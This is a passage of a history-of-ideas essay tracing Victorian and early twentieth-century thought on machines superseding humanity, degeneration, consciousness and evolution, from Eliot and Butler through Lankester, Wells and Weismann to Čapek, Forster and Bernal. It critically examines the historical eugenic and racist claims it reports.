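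Eliot's third stage describes no competition between people and machines. Darwin had argued that the struggle for existence is usually fiercest between similar creatures, because they need the same things. A steel organism that lives on coal and ore would not compete with people for food. It might still take up farmland, poison the air, or burn fuel that people need in winter, and any of these could be enough to finish off a feeble population. Eliot mentions none of them, and being surpassed by machines would not by itself kill people off.

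### Why the winners feel nothing

Theophrastus calls consciousness "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things", but selection removes an idle trait only if it is also a burden. His most violent image makes it a small burden. He calls consciousness a "futile cargo" that screeches like a fowl tied upside down to the saddle of a fast horseman, and a fowl would presumably barely slow the horse.

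But the prediction doesn't depend on consciousness being a burden. Theophrastus expects to find the "fittest existences" among "inorganic combinations", which on his account were never conscious, and he never claims that unfeeling people will outbreed feeling ones. Selection then only has to favour the more capable kind of being, and feeling disappears when conscious beings are replaced, as it did from the work of pulling coaches when locomotives replaced horses.

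This avoids the problem of idle traits, which no argument about human descendants alone could do. But Eliot has to assume that the steel organisms feel nothing, and Theophrastus gives two reasons to think they don't.

Eliot compares the machines with minerals, which change "mutely and painlessly" inside the earth. Small reports Ian Duncan's view, in *Human Forms* (2019), that this passage owes less to Darwin than to an older idea that living things and growing crystals are continuous at the level of molecules. The anatomist Richard Owen and the physicist John Tyndall had revived this idea. Tyndall had wanted to bring life and matter together, but Duncan thinks that Eliot reverses his idea, so that matter advances beyond life and leaves it behind.

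Duncan's reading explains why an essay about machines ends with so much geology, though Theophrastus also says in plain Darwinian terms that the less adapted vanish before the fittest. The comparison is weak evidence about whether machines could feel. If molecules in a brain can produce consciousness, similar arrangements of molecules in a machine might too, and quartz's inability to feel pain is no evidence either way.

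The other reason comes from the theory of habit. Theophrastus has "been given to understand" that our consciousness is a mere stumbling on the way to "unconscious perfection". If people are conscious only of what they do imperfectly, a machine that never blunders should be conscious of nothing. Yet he also says that the fittest beings will be those best able to take in "new groups" of movements, so they must keep learning. On the theory he is borrowing, the pianist stopped noticing his fugue only because he had finished learning it, so machines that never finish learning should remain conscious.

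The machines fill the planet, though they are "blind and deaf as the inmost rock", and bring about changes as intricate as those of human language and its effects. Theophrastus imagines "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence. Monti, in *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, finds that the satire recedes here and that the machines are left with "blind repetitions". The satire does recede, but "blind repetitions" makes the machines duller than Eliot did, since their exchanges still do everything that speech does except mean something to someone.

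### Bulwer-Lytton, Butler and a charge of theft

Eliot's title refers to *The Coming Race* (1871), a novel by her friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton. Its narrator, an American, descends through a mine and finds an underground people called the Vril-ya. They control a force named vril, which can heal the sick or wipe out a city, and they have abolished war, poverty and ambition. They no longer produce great literature, because a contented people without strong passions has little to write about. Mechanical figures do their housework. The narrator escapes, convinced that the Vril-ya will one day come to the surface and destroy us.

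The Vril-ya are conscious, and one of them falls in love with the narrator. Eliot kept the suspicion that perfection would be bad for poetry and the idea of a superior race that would replace humans, but she gave that role to the mechanical servants.

Butler believed that Eliot had also taken a good deal from *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* finds the complaint in his notebooks and in a letter of June 1880, and suggests that his friend Eliza Savage may have given him the idea. In September 1879 Savage told him that her club had kept *Theophrastus Such* for four weeks and that nobody could read it. She wrote that the only readable bit was "a most barefaced crib" from *Erewhon*.

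*Babbage Meets Darwin* treats it as perfectly possible that Eliot arrived at her ideas independently. She had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, had been close to Herbert Spencer since the early 1850s, and knew the Darwins. Lewes had written at length about whether animals are machines. This explains where she found evolution and automatism, but not why her dialogue follows the debate in *Erewhon* so closely. In both, one side says that machines will breed and supersede us, and the other replies that they are only our limbs and would die out without us. It seems more likely than not that Eliot drew on *Erewhon* directly, and a note in *Babbage Meets Darwin* allows that she was perhaps alluding to it on purpose.

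When *Erewhon* came out anonymously, many readers took it for Bulwer-Lytton's sequel to *The Coming Race*, and sales fell by 90% after Butler's name became known. Some people suspected Butler of plagiarism. If Eliot was borrowing from Butler, she may have enjoyed the joke. The critic Marc Redfield has asked whether she was deliberately plagiarising a plagiarist, but nobody can prove that she was.

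Eliot left out Butler's best argument, in which rival mill-owners multiply machines because each is afraid of falling behind. She added the idea that the machines would remain unconscious, whereas Butler's philosopher in *Erewhon* had expected them to become conscious. In the index to Anger and Vranken's *Victorian Automata* (2024), an entry for Suzy Anger's chapter describes Eliot as "melding Butler and Huxley together", which fairly describes her originality.

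### "Nobody really holds them"

Trost calls the final vision absurd. Theophrastus replies that it is "well argued from the premises", and Trost fiercely asks whose premises, hoping they are not meant to be his. "Heaven forbid!" says Theophrastus, explaining that they seem to be flying in the air with other germs and have settled among his own melancholy fancies. "Nobody really holds them," he adds, and they are as far from real belief as walking on one's head for a show is from running to catch a train.

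Small therefore reads the essay as a parody of two prophets. Theophrastus leaps from what a machine can do in one narrow job to what machines will do everywhere, while Trost is just as extravagant in the other direction, and neither has any authority. In her view, Eliot foresaw the way people would talk about machines better than she foresaw the machines themselves. James Buzard had offered a darker reading, in which Theophrastus, and perhaps Eliot too, might be wishing that the horseman would ride faster and leave self-important humanity behind. Small answers that Buzard overlooks the dialogue form and how comically extreme both speakers are.

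Small is right that we cannot simply attribute Theophrastus's opinions to Eliot. The closing disclaimer guards against this, and the next essay in the book argues that no theory of human wellbeing can disregard "the influences which have made us human". But Eliot gives Theophrastus most of the words and all the memorable ones, while by the end Trost says only "Pooh!" and "Absurd!" Buzard was responding to real contempt in the essay for creatures who make "an intolerable noise and fuss" over every ant-like performance. Still, a person can feel that contempt and want people to be quieter without wanting them to go extinct.

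Eliot also seems to have taken the instruments seriously. Jessica Thomas, reviewing *Victorian Automata* for the British Society for Literature and Science (2024), reports that Shuttleworth finds Eliot fascinated by machines that could explore a world beyond the human senses, but also afraid for authors if machines could make their own transcriptions of everyday life.

If the conclusion is absurd, at least one premise must be false, but Eliot never says which. In the chapter *The Poetry of Conscious Automatism*, Anger reads the essay alongside Lewes's *Physical Basis of Mind* (1877), which opposed Huxley's theory. The volume's index identifies Trost as a stand-in for Lewes. On that reading, the false premise is that consciousness does nothing. This fits Trost's remark that machines "obey the mandates of our consciousness", which assumes that consciousness gives orders. But he never defends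 the remark, even after Theophrastus calls consciousness a parasite. If Trost is Lewes, Eliot left out Lewes's main argument, that some feeling guides the nerves wherever they act intelligently.

Some people held individual premises, but hardly anyone held them all. Huxley had told a wide audience that we are conscious automata, and Clifford had said that all competent people agreed with something very similar. But Huxley did not predict that machines would replace us, and Alfred Marshall had devised his imaginary machine, which could learn and breed, as a way to study the mind.

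Theophrastus judges belief by conduct, as in his example of running from an explosion. This test cannot show that an automatist like Huxley doubts his own theory. Huxley would have run from an explosion as fast as Trost, and his theory predicts that he would, since on his view the fear does not move the legs. The test works much better on the prediction about machines. People who truly expected machines to exterminate their descendants would presumably act on that belief, as the Erewhonians did by destroying their machines, whereas Theophrastus admired a machine at the Bank of England.

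## Degeneration from Lankester to Wells, 1880 to 1901

George Eliot imagined humans growing pale and pulpy once machines left them nothing to do, but she gave no biological reason why idleness would change a species. The zoologist Ray Lankester offered one a few months after her book came out, in a lecture to the British Association at Sheffield on 22 August 1879. Most of the lecture was about barnacles and sea squirts, and he discussed the future of Europeans only near the end.

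### Barnacles and sea squirts

In *Degeneration* (1880), the printed version of the lecture, Lankester attacked his colleagues' assumption that natural selection either improves an animal's structure or leaves it alone. This assumption had led them to take the simplest living shellfish for relics of the first shellfish. Lankester pointed out that selection could also make an animal simpler. He defined degeneration as a gradual change of structure that adapts an organism to "less varied and less complex conditions of life". An animal could lose an organ without degenerating in this sense. The horse has lost four of the five toes on each foot, but Lankester thought the animal as a whole had advanced.

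He thought the usual cause of degeneration was a new way of life in which food and safety come easily. He didn't spell out the steps, but they are easy to supply. An active animal needs legs to reach its food and eyes to find it. If a species can feed without moving, individuals with poor legs and eyes survive as well as the rest, and those that put less energy into these organs may leave more eggs.

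Lankester's most extreme case was *Sacculina*, a relative of crabs and shrimps. It hatches as a swimming larva with jointed limbs. The adult lives on a hermit crab as a bag of eggs, drawing food from the crab's juices through root-like threads. A barnacle hatches as the same kind of larva, fixes its head to a piece of wood and loses its organs of sight and touch. It spends the rest of its life sweeping food towards its stomach with its legs. He quoted a naturalist who compared this to a man standing on his head and kicking food into his mouth.

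An adult sea squirt has a leathery, bottle-shaped body with two openings. It lives attached to a rock and pumps water through itself. Its larva looks like a tadpole and has gill slits, a stiff rod where a backbone would be, a tubular nerve cord with a brain at the front, and an eye inside the brain. Lankester knew of no animals except vertebrates that had all four. The larva fastens its head to a stone, its tail and eye disappear, and its nerve cord withers, leaving only a small mass of nerve tissue. Lankester concluded that sea squirts descend from active animals related to fish. Zoologists still count sea squirts among the closest living relatives of the vertebrates.

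The larvae are the best evidence in the lecture. Lankester admitted that nobody would have guessed the sea squirt's ancestry if its tadpole stage had vanished. But he argued that naturalists could assume degeneration without such evidence wherever an animal's habits made it likely, and he proposed that sponges, corals, starfish and oysters had all degenerated. This made the idea very hard to refute, since almost any animal that stayed in one place could count as degenerate.

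Lankester had even less evidence for degeneration in people. He said an active man may degenerate when he comes into a fortune, as Rome did when it acquired the riches of the ancient world. He thought modern Europeans might be drifting towards the state of "intellectual Barnacles or Ascidians" (sea squirts). They would give up their reason, as the larva loses its tail and eye, and settle into contented enjoyment, ignorance and superstition.

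By Lankester's own account, though, every child is still born with reason and an open mind, and loses them to dogma while growing up. That is a failure of teaching, which better teaching could repair in one generation, whereas an adult barnacle cannot regain its eyes. Lankester's own remedy was the study of science.

Lankester's degenerate European has lost his intellect but kept his pleasures, while Eliot's machines have intellect but no pleasures. A sea squirt may well feel nothing, but it also lacks intelligence. An unconscious successor could evolve only if feeling disappeared while intelligence remained, and natural selection does not preserve intelligence when life is easy.

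### Maudsley and the cooling sun

Henry Maudsley, who in 1870 had calmly described how skills become unconscious, ended *Body and Will* (1883) by predicting the decay of the human race. The Spectator's *Dr. Maudsley on Personal and Social Degeneration*, a review from that July, quotes his forecast. He argued that all life depends on the sun's heat, so vitality would dwindle as the sun failed. The highest products of evolution, such as moral feeling, would decay first. The decline would be much faster than the original progress, because a declining society breeds antisocial people who hasten its decline, as the poisons of a rotting body hasten its rotting. He expected "savages of a decomposing civilisation", more vicious than any before them and less capable of improvement.

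Many physicists then agreed with Maudsley about the sun. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that it could not shine for many more millions of years without some unknown source of energy. Physicists later found that source, nuclear fusion, which should last about five billion more years. The sun will grow hotter for most of that time. Even if Maudsley had been right about the sun, a colder earth would not obviously produce worse people. It would make food scarce, and according to Lankester's theory, scarcity protects against degeneration.

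Maudsley cited old age as evidence that the highest faculties are lost first. He thought the old lose their ideals, enthusiasms and sympathy, and are left with "a life in sensations and habits". The Spectator replied that he had formed this view by studying mental disease, and that in people who have lived well, conscience outlasts the senses. Each side generalised from the old people it knew, and neither explained why a species should age as a person does.

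The reviewer also noticed that Maudsley had attributed a modern poem to Homer. Maudsley had contrasted its calm description of the death of Achilles with modern emotion to show that the latter was already diseased. The poem was by a clergyman, the Rev. O. Ogle, and The Spectator itself had printed it less than two years before.

Maudsley's degenerates lose conscience, sympathy and steady will, and vice and selfish habit take over, but they remain fully conscious. One symptom he complained of was "howling displays of self-consciousness" when somebody died.

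He was also using "degeneration" in a medical sense. In 1857 the French psychiatrist Bénédict Morel had described it as an inherited sickness that grows worse in each generation until the family becomes sterile. *Sacculina*, however, is healthy and produces many eggs. Degenerates would soon die out by themselves if Morel was right, but could flourish for millions of years if Lankester was. Writers who applied the word to other people often combined the two ideas, describing the degenerate as both diseased and dangerously fertile.

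### Wells's descendants of man

H. G. Wells had studied biology under Huxley in London in 1884 and 1885. In "Zoological Retrogression", an article for the *Gentleman's Magazine* of September 1891, he retold the story of the sea squirt and made fun of readers who thought evolution was a steady climb towards themselves. He added that a lowly form might rise again. In his account, land animals descended from unsuccessful fish that ended up in muddy water and began breathing air. He concluded that nothing in science guaranteed humanity its place, and that some humble creature might already be evolving to sweep humans away. He named it "the Coming Beast" and gave it appetite, endurance and destructiveness, but did not describe its mind.

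Wells's "The Man of the Year Million", which the *Pall Mall Gazette* printed in November 1893, takes the opposite view. Brain and hands grow because civilised people use them, and everything else withers. People lose their teeth once cooks soften their food, and their stomachs once chemists can digest it outside the body. The last human beings soak in baths of nourishing fluid, hop about on their hands, and retreat underground as the sun cools. Chemistry and machinery make up for their lost muscle and digestion. They are certainly conscious, and they still have emotions, though reason now controls them. It is unclear how seriously Wells meant the theory, since he credited it to a Professor Holzkopf, whose name is German for "blockhead".

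In *The Time Machine* (1895), Wells imagined the intellect degenerating too. McNabb (2015), in *The Beast Within*, connects this novel and the later *The Island of Doctor Moreau* with scientific arguments of the 1890s about where human evolution was heading. In *The Time Machine*, the Time Traveller arrives in the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, who are small, pretty, lazy and incurious. They live on fruit and, like children, tire of him within minutes. He decides that they descend from a ruling class that had abolished danger and want. "There is no intelligence where there is no change and no need of change," he says. Spencer and Butler had said much the same about consciousness. But the Eloi have lost their strength and intellect, with nothing to replace them, and kept their feelings. They laugh and they dread the dark. One of them, Weena, becomes attached to the Traveller after he saves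 her from drowning, and she is frantic whenever he leaves her.

The Eloi can live without being useful because of the Morlocks, who descend from workers driven underground. The Morlocks can no longer tolerate daylight but have kept some skill with machinery. They clothe the Eloi and eat them. The Traveller supposes that they go on making the clothes from an old habit of service, much as a standing horse paws the ground. Here Wells comes close to describing the automatism of habit. Yet the Morlocks also seem curious. They clean and oil the stolen time machine, and the Traveller suspects that they took part of it to pieces to find out what it was for.

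The invaders in *The War of the Worlds* (1898) are armed versions of the man of the year million, and the narrator mentions the 1893 article. A Martian is mostly brain, with two bunches of tentacles for hands. It has no gut, and injects itself with the blood of living people. It never sleeps, it reproduces by budding, and it changes machines as people change clothes. The narrator suggests that a brain without a body would become "a mere selfish intelligence", without the emotional foundation that humans have.

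Wells's Martians come closer to an unconscious successor than any of his other Victorian creatures. The suggestion that they lack emotion had some scientific support, because William James had argued in 1884 that an emotion is our feeling of changes in the body. Without the racing heart and the trembling, he said, nothing of fear would be left. But a being without a racing heart could still see, hear, plan and want things. Wells also gives the Martians an emotion in the same sentence on the first page that describes their intellects as "vast and cool and unsympathetic", where they look at the earth with envy.

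Bacteria kill the Martians in the end. The narrator suggests that either bacteria never arose on Mars or Martian hygiene eliminated them long ago. If hygiene eliminated them, the Martians died from the kind of degeneration that Lankester attributed to easy safety. Once no germs were left to kill Martians with poor defences, natural selection stopped maintaining those defences.

*The First Men in the Moon* (1901) drops natural selection almost entirely. The Selenites, who live inside the moon, fit each individual to its job by training and surgery. A future mathematician's brain swells while his limbs shrink. He can no longer laugh except at a sudden paradox, and his deepest emotion is a new computation. Young machine-minders grow up in jars with only their forelimbs sticking out. Each Selenite gains skill at its work and loses whatever the work does not need, but it remains conscious, if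 rather narrowly. The only unconscious ones are unemployed labourers, whom the authorities drug until there is work for them.

The Selenites never threaten to replace humans, and Wells was thinking more about employers than about evolution. Cavor, the scientist who describes the jars, finds them unpleasant but kinder than the earthly practice of "leaving children to grow into human beings, and then making machines of them".

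### Weismann's mice

The 1893 article relies on use-inheritance, which the German zoologist August Weismann had been attacking for ten years. He argued that the cells that become eggs and sperm separate early from those that build the rest of the body, and that changes in a muscle or a brain cannot reach them. A man who never lifts anything will have weak arms, but his children will not inherit that weakness.

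Weismann also cut the tails off mice for five generations. The mutilated parents had 901 young, all with normal tails. This refuted the popular belief that injuries pass to offspring, but it was a poor test of disuse, since the tails had been cut off rather than left unused. Worker ants were stronger evidence against the idea that the effects of disuse are inherited. They have lost their wings, and because they usually leave no offspring, they cannot have passed on the effects of not flying.

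Herbert Spencer replied in *The Inadequacy of "Natural Selection"* (1893), citing experiments in which the physiologist Ernst Weber touched people's skin with the two points of a pair of compasses. Fingertips can distinguish two points about a twelfth of an inch apart, the tip of the tongue does better still, and the skin of the back does far worse. Spencer could not believe that such fine differences had ever saved anyone's life, so he attributed them to the inherited effects of practice. The tongue is a bad example for his argument, because an animal that notices a splinter of bone in its mouth may well live longer than one that doesn't. Practice during a single life can also sharpen touch without anyone inheriting the improvement. Biologists did not come to agree with Weismann on this point until well into the twentieth century.

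This did not abolish degeneration, since two ways remain for an unused organ to disappear. Weismann described one himself. If selection stops weeding out bad eyes, animals with bad eyes breed as freely as the others, and hereditary faults pile up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one newborn in 10,000 has a new fault that spoils its eyes, and that all its descendants inherit the fault. In a dark cave it does no harm, so after *t* generations the share of animals with sound eyes is

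0.9999^*t*.

Wells allowed a believable amount of time for degeneration, but Lankester did not. Half the population has bad eyes after about 6,900 generations. Lankester held up the Parthenon as a reproach to his contemporaries, but it was built only about 90 generations before his lecture, and fewer than 1% of people would have acquired bad eyes in that time. Wells gave the Eloi 32,000 generations, enough for 96% to have bad eyes.

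Relaxed selection also weakens an earlier reassurance about consciousness. A useless trait can disappear even if it places no burden on the organism, because selection does not remove the faults that build up in it. If Huxley's "special apparatus" for consciousness existed and did nothing useful, it would slowly break down. Consciousness would be safe if it were a true by-product of the brain's work, because any fault that destroyed it would also damage that work, and selection would remove the fault.

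### What an eye costs

An unused organ can also disappear because it takes a lot of energy to maintain. The Mexican tetra has one form that lives in rivers and sees well, and another that lives in caves and has no working eyes. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) used the oxygen consumption of the eyes and the visual parts of the brain to calculate how much energy sight takes, as National Geographic's *How This Cave-Dwelling Fish Lost Its Eyes to Evolution* (2015) explains. In a fish weighing one gram, sight took 15% of the energy the animal used at rest. The share fell to 5% in a fish of 8.5 grams, because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body.

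15% is a lot for a young fish in a cave with little to eat. A blind fish doesn't necessarily leave 15% more offspring, but even a 1% advantage would spread blindness several times faster than the faults in the example would spread on their own.

It is less certain that saving energy made the fish blind. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, note that cavefish embryos still begin to build eyes, which then degenerate, so any saving must come mainly from not maintaining them. Charles Breder, who knew the caves well, doubted that the fish were short of food, though even plentiful food is harder to find in the dark. Some genes that affect the eyes also affect other organs, so selection for another trait may have damaged the eyes. Culver and colleagues think it most likely that both selection and the build-up of harmless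 mutations played a part.

Some South American electric fish that live in caves also support the second explanation. They have lost their eyes but still produce electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that these fish have enough to eat and did not lose their eyes to save energy.

For human beings, plentiful food supports one explanation and weakens the other. It relaxes selection for strength and cleverness, but it also makes saving energy less worthwhile. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a famine might favour small brains if brains had stopped being useful. The Eloi, with fruit all around them, had little to gain from saving energy. *Sacculina* benefits even when food is plentiful, because it can turn everything it saves into more eggs. Unless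 the Eloi did the same, they had to decay slowly, through relaxed selection.

Nobody could make the same calculation for consciousness. Moran and colleagues could measure how much energy the fish used for sight because they knew which tissue was responsible for it, but no physiologist knows what part of the brain's energy, if any, goes to feeling rather than to the work that accompanies it.

### Race, class and disability

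Lankester rejected the old doctrine that all "savage races" had fallen from civilisation, but he thought that many of them had. He named the modern Egyptians and some of the Indians of Central America, and thought that the Fuegians, the Bushmen and the Australians showed signs of more cultivated ancestors. He described no signs comparable to the sea squirt's tadpole. Simple tools don't show that a people's anatomy has become simpler, because an art can be lost in a generation if those who know it die. His examples also contradict his theory that degeneration follows when food and safety come easily. Few people had a harder time getting either than the Fuegians, and the theory would apply better to the aristocracy.

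In Britain, writers used the word "degeneration" about the poor of the large towns. The Cardiff physiologist John Berry Haycraft based *Darwinism and Race Progress* on lectures to the Royal College of Physicians. The book's preface is dated October 1894, and its contents list describes segregation as "not yet practicable" but "ultimately a Necessary Practice".

Both sides of this argument used Weismann's biology. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, found it cheering because, if bad housing and drink do not alter heredity, slum children inherit no harm from their parents' conditions. Those who wanted to control breeding replied that good housing could not alter heredity either, so reform was useless and only selection would help. Their reply assumed that bad heredity caused poverty, which they still had to prove.

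During the Boer War, the British army rejected so many recruits as unfit that the government appointed a committee to investigate physical deterioration. In 1904 the committee reported no evidence of a general hereditary decline, and blamed overcrowding, bad food and neglect. Over the following century, the average height of British men rose by about ten centimetres. Better food and less childhood disease could have caused that increase, which was too fast for natural selection to have produced in four or five generations.

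In "Human Evolution, an Artificial Process" (1896), Wells argued that people are born much as they were in the Stone Age, and that nearly everything we call civilisation is training. Yet in *Anticipations* (1901) he wrote that the "black, and brown, and dirty-white, and yellow people" who did not meet the new standards of efficiency "will have to go". If training made most of the difference between people, he had no grounds for condemning races.

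A related idea harmed people with intellectual disabilities. Jarrett (2020), in *Consciousness reduced*, shows that psychologists used "idiots", then a medical term, to fill the gap between animals and human beings. Psychologists thought these people's minds had stopped at an early stage of evolution rather than slipped back to one, so Jarrett distinguishes the idea from degeneration and eugenics. The idea bears more directly on consciousness. George Romanes, who inherited Darwin's notes on instinct, watched two rotifers, which are microscopic animals, wrestling in a dish of water. He was half inclined to credit them with conscious determination, yet he found little or no consciousness in the residents of asylums.

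His evidence would not have convinced a sceptic. He cited Italian research in which "idiots" reacted faster than other people, and took their speed as proof that they did not think, but he could also have called them dull if they had reacted slowly. Darwin relied mostly on second-hand anecdotes, such as a report of one unusually hairy patient. John Langdon Down, who ran an asylum in Surrey, sorted his white patients into five races by their faces and explained the resemblance as a return to ancestral types. The condition now named after him comes from an extra copy of a chromosome, occurs in every population and has nothing to do with remote ancestry.

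In 1904 Martin Barr, the superintendent of an institution in Pennsylvania, wrote that the idiot "intelligently sees nothing, feels nothing, hears nothing, does nothing". Yet the people he saw there ate, laughed and cried, and most Victorians would have credited a dog with feeling on the same evidence. Historians disagree about how much eugenics contributed to Britain's Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, but Jarrett traces one of its categories, the "moral imbecile", to this psychology. The Act allowed the authorities to confine people in institutions, sometimes for life, and Parliament did not repeal it until 1959.

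## Robots, insect societies and organised mankind, 1907 to 1950

Ray Lankester had described how the parasite *Sacculina* lost its limbs once it no longer had to look for food. The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought that a motionless parasite's consciousness would become dormant too. In *Creative Evolution* (1907) he defined consciousness as an "arithmetical difference" between potential and real activity, meaning that a creature is conscious to the extent that it could be doing something other than what it is doing. Consciousness is most intense when someone deliberates, because many actions are open to him and he has not yet performed any. A sleepwalker has only one action open to him and is already performing it, so the difference is zero.

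On this definition a falling stone also has zero consciousness, but only because it never had any idea of what it was doing. The sleepwalker does have an idea of what he is doing, but his action fits it so closely that he does not notice it. Bergson's evidence was that consciousness may return when something blocks the action, much as Samuel Butler's steamer passengers noticed the propeller when it stopped.

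Choice explains deliberation better than it explains pain. A patient tied down for surgery without an anaesthetic can do almost nothing, yet he feels great pain. Bergson had argued in 1896 that pain is an effort made by a part of the body that cannot escape harm. He may be right, but then the strength of a feeling no longer depends on how many actions are available.

Bergson did not expect human consciousness to go to sleep, because he thought the human brain could set a new habit against an old one and so escape both, which other animals cannot do. But he thought the danger remained, since every free act leaves a habit behind it, and he described our freedom as "dogged by automatism". In 1911, in a Birmingham lecture in memory of Thomas Huxley, he applied the idea to whole societies. He said that ants and bees live in admirable order, but that the colony and its members go round in the same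 circle like sleepwalkers. Bergson's link to the Victorian debate through Herbert Spencer is documented, since he admired Spencer as a young man and wrote *Creative Evolution* partly against him. His ideas also resemble Butler's, but Butler does not seem to have influenced him.

In his poem "Before Life and After", published in *Time's Laughingstocks* (1909), Thomas Hardy wished for consciousness to end. He looks back to an age before anything could feel, "when all went well", and things broke and faded without anyone minding. After "the disease of feeling" appeared, that age ended, and Hardy asks how long it will be before "nescience", or not knowing, returns. Eduard von Hartmann had hoped for much the same thing, and had also proposed a way to bring it about.

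Hardy imagines no successor in the poem. The world he misses went well only in the sense that nothing in it suffered. He adds a value judgement to the older arguments, that consciousness harms those who have it. George Eliot's Theophrastus had called it useless. In a note of 1889 Hardy had already suggested that human nerves were too highly developed for the world they had to live in. He said that his views agreed with those of Darwin, Huxley and Spencer, whom he had read. Any connection between the poem and Eliot's essay is guesswork.

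### Loeb's caterpillars

In *The Mechanistic Conception of Life* (1912), the physiologist Jacques Loeb described experiments on the caterpillars of the brown-tail moth. These caterpillars wake in spring and climb to the tips of branches, where the first buds are opening, as if they knew where to find food. Loeb put hungry caterpillars in a glass tube with one end towards a window, and they crawled to that end and stayed there. If he put leaves at the other end, they still stayed near the window and starved a short way from the food. Caterpillars that had eaten were no longer attracted to light, so in nature they are free to crawl back down in search of more leaves.

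Loeb explained this without mentioning hunger or knowledge. When more light falls on one eye than the other, it speeds up a chemical change on that side. The muscles on the two sides of the body then pull unequally, and the animal turns until both eyes receive the same amount of light. After that it can only go straight ahead.

In a later book, published in 1918, Loeb pointed to a machine that did the same. The American inventors John Hammond and Benjamin Miessner had built a three-wheeled box that used two light-sensitive selenium cells at the front to steer itself after a lamp. Alfred Marshall's learning machine, by contrast, had existed only on paper. Loeb saw no more reason to attribute sensations of brightness or curiosity to a simple animal than to Hammond's box.

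The glass tube experiment shows that what looks like a search for food can be a reaction to light. It cannot show that the caterpillar feels nothing, since a forced movement might still come with a strong sense of being pulled. Loeb took his theory from research on how plants bend towards light. Butler's potato, which grew towards the cellar window, would have been a good example for him, but nothing suggests that he knew of it.

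### Forster's Machine and Čapek's robots

Butler's philosopher in *Erewhon* had warned that people would become unable to live without machines. In "The Machine Stops" (1909), E. M. Forster imagined the machines breaking down once people depended on them. Each person lives alone underground in a six-sided room, "like the cell of a bee". A single worldwide Machine supplies food, air, medicine, music and conversation. Vashti, who lectures on music without leaving her armchair, has become a "swaddled lump of flesh". The authorities kill any baby that looks likely to grow up strong, on the grounds that an athlete would be miserable there.

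The Machine has a Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else. Gasping noises begin to interrupt the music, and Vashti complains. Later the bath water smells, and the beds fail to appear. The Mending Apparatus has broken down, and nobody can repair it because technicians have come to know more about their own parts and less about their neighbours'. People have served the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". When the Machine stops, everyone underground dies.

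Butler's mill-owners could not afford to give up their looms, but some people still knew how a loom worked. In Forster's story, knowledge of the Machine is divided among so many people that no one person could use it. The Machine is no rival to humanity, because it depends on people. Vashti's son Kuno says that "if it could work without us, it would let us die", but it cannot, and it dies with its users. The users keep their feelings to the end, but mostly feel disgust and fright. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* records that Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work. Forster also called the story a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's early heavens.

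In 1920 the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* ("Rossum's Universal Robots"), a play about workers without feelings. According to Ćirković (2021), in *Robot at 100*, Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from *robota*, hard and usually forced labour. The robots in the play are made of artificial flesh, and Čapek later insisted that he had imagined biological machines.

The factory's manager explains the design to a visitor, Helena Glory. A human being enjoys playing the violin and going for walks, but neither helps with weaving or adding up. Young Rossum, an engineer, therefore left out everything that did not contribute to work. Feeling is a disadvantage because it adds to the cost of a worker, and customers buy the cheaper model.

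The saving is smaller than it looked, because robots that feel no pain put their hands into machinery, break their fingers without noticing and have to be repaired. The company's physiologist, Dr Gall, is therefore trying to make them feel pain, "for industrial reasons". The company has come to share William James's view that pain is useful. But pain may be unnecessary here, since a robot with a sensor and a good reflex, like Marshall's machine, would keep its fingers whether or not the damage hurt.

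Helena later persuades Gall to make some of the robots more like people, hoping that robots and humans will get on better, but these robots learn to hate. By then humans have stopped having children. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They then discover that Helena has burned the only instructions for making more of them. At the end two robots fall in love, each offers to die in the other's place, and Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

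The beings that inherit the earth in *R.U.R.* can therefore love and grieve. Ćirković observes that the play ends in something close to genocide without leaving us outraged, and the robots' feelings are surely one reason. The play would have been much closer to Eliot if it had ended with efficient robots with no inner life going back to work. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* compares the robot-run factory with Butler's society of machines that reproduce collectively, but finds only a resemblance. Čapek himself connected his robots with the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend.

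### Bernal and Stapledon on the remote future

The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal was content for human beings to be replaced, provided that they turned themselves into their successors. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) he proposed hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. A globe would run on sunlight, take in meteoric matter, repair its own skin and build further globes. The globes would differ from one another and compete for light and material, until competition drove some colony out of the solar system. Bernal was applying Butler's and Marshall's idea of evolving machines to globes that contained entire societies.

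In Bernal's account, people would change too. After a person had lived an ordinary life for 60 to 120 years, an operation would move the brain into a cylinder, where machinery would keep it alive and connect it to whatever senses and limbs it required. Later operations would join brains together, so that a compound mind could outlive every brain in it. Durable artificial material would gradually replace living tissue. Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". In the last stage, humanity would spread out into clouds of atoms that communicate by radiation, and there, he wrote, "consciousness itself may end or vanish". He said this might be an end or a beginning.

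Bernal gave no reason why consciousness should vanish, and the previous stage, with its joined minds, suggests the opposite. He also didn't address a difficulty with his gradual method. If surgeons replaced a brain a little at a time and the patient went on talking sensibly, nobody could tell from the conversation whether the patient was feeling less and less. People could lose feeling well before the stage of clouds of atoms, while seeing themselves as improved.

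He allowed for people who refused to take part. They might stay on the earth in a kind of human zoo, run so well that they never noticed it. This is very like Butler's forecast in 1863 that machines would keep us as we keep horses and dogs, although no one has shown that Butler influenced him.

Other writers of these years were also cheerful about machines succeeding humanity. In John W. Campbell's magazine story "The Last Evolution" (1932), one of the last two people alive consoles the other with the thought that the machines will go on, in "a better flesh". S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), in which machines design their own offspring and humanity dies out, is gloomier, but it too treats the machines' succession as the next stage of evolution.

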